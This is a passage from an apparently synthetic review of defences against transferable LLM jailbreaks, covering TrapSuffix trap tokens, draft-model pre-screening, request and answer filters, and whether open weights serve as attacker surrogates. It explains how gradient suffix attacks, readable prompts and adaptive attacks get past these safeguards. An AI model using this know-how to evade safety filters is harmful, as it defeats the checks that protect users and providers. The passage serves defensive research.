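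### Trapping the search for a suffix

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, try to spoil the search that produces adversarial suffixes. They pick a set of "trap" tokens that are rare in ordinary text, then fine-tune the model so that:

- a suffix with a trap token looks better to the search than a similar one without it;
- the model still gives such a suffix little chance of drawing out the harmful answer;
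- the gradient points towards the trap tokens;
- the model answers trapped suffixes harmlessly but without refusing, so that an attacker who only checks for refusals stops too early.

The search should then either stall or produce a suffix containing trap tokens, which the developer can recognise.

Du and colleagues tested five suffix attacks on three open models. The average success rate fell from 53% to about 1%. (The abstract gives "below 0.01%", but the results are fractions, and the average is 0.01.) This rate counts only jailbreaks that the developer can't trace. The paper also reports 124 jailbreaks, of which 109 were traceable. If these come from all 1,500 attempts, as seems likely, about 8% of attempts still drew a harmful answer. Tracing may help a provider ban an account or block a string, but the answer has already gone out unless the provider checks for trap tokens first. One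 attack accounted for 91 of the traceable jailbreaks. Across the other four attacks, 18 of 33 jailbreaks were traceable.

The results on transfer depend on which model has the defence. Suffixes made on an original model never worked on its defended version, in any of the three families. This could help a company that builds a private model from public weights, since an attacker would naturally use the public version as the surrogate. The defence does much less for closed models when a developer applies it to the open surrogate. Du and colleagues sent suffixes to Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 mini, with these average success rates:

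| Surrogate | Original version | Version with traps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Vicuna 13B | 2.0% | 3.7% |

An attacker also has no reason to pick the trapped version while the original is still available, and anyone with the weights can train them further. Du and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the trap tokens and avoided them. GCG failed on all 25 requests, even with up to 4,000 steps, but the suffixes no longer carried any trace. GCG had broken only 16% of requests without the defence, so its true success rate with it could still be several per cent. The defence works only against attacks that search for a suffix step by step, not against handwritten prompts.

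### Screening requests with small models

Defenders can also use transfer. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, reasoned that a prompt that jailbreaks a large model will often get a harmful answer from a small one too. Their safeguard sends each request to a model with about 130 million parameters, which writes 20 draft answers. A guard model, Llama Guard 2, checks the drafts, and if it marks more than 15% of them as unsafe (at least four), the request never reaches the large model.

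The safeguard can work even if the small model doesn't fall for every jailbreak. Almost none of the drafts for harmless requests were unsafe, whereas jailbreak prompts often produced at least a few unsafe ones. Compared with a guard that reads only the request, the safeguard let through 32% fewer jailbreaks on average. The reduction was 57% for GCG's suffixes but only about 8% for AutoDAN's readable prompts. Its accuracy on harmless requests was 98%, about the same as the guard alone. It caught attacks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while checking the large model's finished answer took up to 334 seconds on the researchers' hardware.

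The very small models probably have little safety training, so some of their unsafe drafts may show only that the request was harmful, not that a jailbreak worked. The safeguard would still benefit from these drafts, but the results would be weaker evidence about transfer. An attacker who knows which small model the provider uses could look for prompts that affect only the large one. Cai and colleagues think differences in vocabulary would make this difficult, but the small models they used are public, so the attacker could test prompts on the small model in private.

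### Filters around the model

Luo and Han tested filters and other defences that leave the model unchanged. They measured how much each defence reduced the success of five attacks, two of them built on open models, on average against Vicuna and GPT-3.5. They also measured how much each one lowered the quality of ordinary answers from Llama 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o.

| Defence | Reduction in attack success | Loss of answer quality |
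|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable text | 19.2% | 8.9% |
| Prompt Guard, a small classifier, on requests | 54.0% | 0.8% |
| WildGuard, a larger guard model, on requests | 79.9% | 9.6% |
| Best combination of ways to modify requests | 30.5% | 13.9% |
| Llama Guard on answers | 67.0% | 4.1% |
| Two filters on requests and two on answers | 94.6% | 7.8% |

The filter for improbable text targets gradient-made suffixes most directly. In Du and colleagues' tests, it cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 71% to 9%, but had no effect on AutoDAN's readable prompts for any of the three models. An attacker can therefore avoid the filter by starting from a handwritten prompt. Cai and colleagues found that it also blocked 12% of harmless requests.

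Combining filters worked better than any single one, and the gains held up on newer models. The combination in the last row reduced attack success by 92% on GPT-5.4 mini and 96% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It also rejected 7% to 8% of harmless questions that sounded risky, such as one about a fictional character's credit card. A lighter pair of request filters rejected only 1.2% of those questions and reduced attack success by 90% and 85% on the same two models.

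Luo and Han chose their attacks using unprotected models and did not adapt them to the filters. Adapted attacks can do far better. Hofer and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Nasr and others used them to get past 12 published defences with success rates above 90%. But adapting an attack requires either knowing the defence or probing it repeatedly. Someone who relies on transfer alone sends the closed service nothing until the attack is ready, so they cannot probe its filters. If the provider also keeps the filters' details private, the filters should protect best against this kind of attacker.

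### Whether open models endanger closed ones

The transfer argument against open releases is that they give attackers surrogates. Cai and colleagues say that transfer lowers the barrier for attackers, who can prepare jailbreaks without using the target. The 2023 suffixes came from models built on Meta's leaked LLaMA, and attacks on images still rely on encoders that anyone can download. Imitating a closed model's answers usually requires open weights to start from, which Vicuna's developers and Angell and colleagues both had. Developers can't recall published weights that turn out to make a good surrogate.

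Defenders of open releases can point out that injections made on an open model almost never worked on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Direct queries and handwritten templates did better, and attackers could still use both if no open model existed. Defenders can also argue that attackers already have many surrogates, so one more may add little. In Liu and colleagues' tests on image classifiers, success rose by a constant amount each time the number of surrogates doubled. At that rate, adding a 65th classifier to 64 would give only about 2% of the gain from a doubling.

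That calculation assumes the new model is similar to existing open ones, but a close relative of a closed model is different. The objection to open models is therefore strongest for releases of this kind, and it mostly concerns the company that makes them.

Defenders also lose if developers stop publishing weights. Llama Guard, WildGuard and the small models in Cai and colleagues' safeguard are all open, and defenders need access to other models to train on attacks developed against them. Outside researchers could also separate the effects of safety training and filters only because they could run Llama 2 and Llama 3 themselves.

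Hofer and colleagues leave open whether the transfer gap will persist as open models approach the abilities of the leading closed ones. If the gap narrows, the consequences will differ by type of attack. A user who wants harmful instructions has less reason to jailbreak a closed model when an open one is as capable, because they can remove the open model's refusals and ask it directly. But an attacker who wants to mislead another person's assistant with an altered picture or a planted instruction has to affect the model that person uses, so better surrogates would make these attacks more dangerous even if open and closed models were equally capable.
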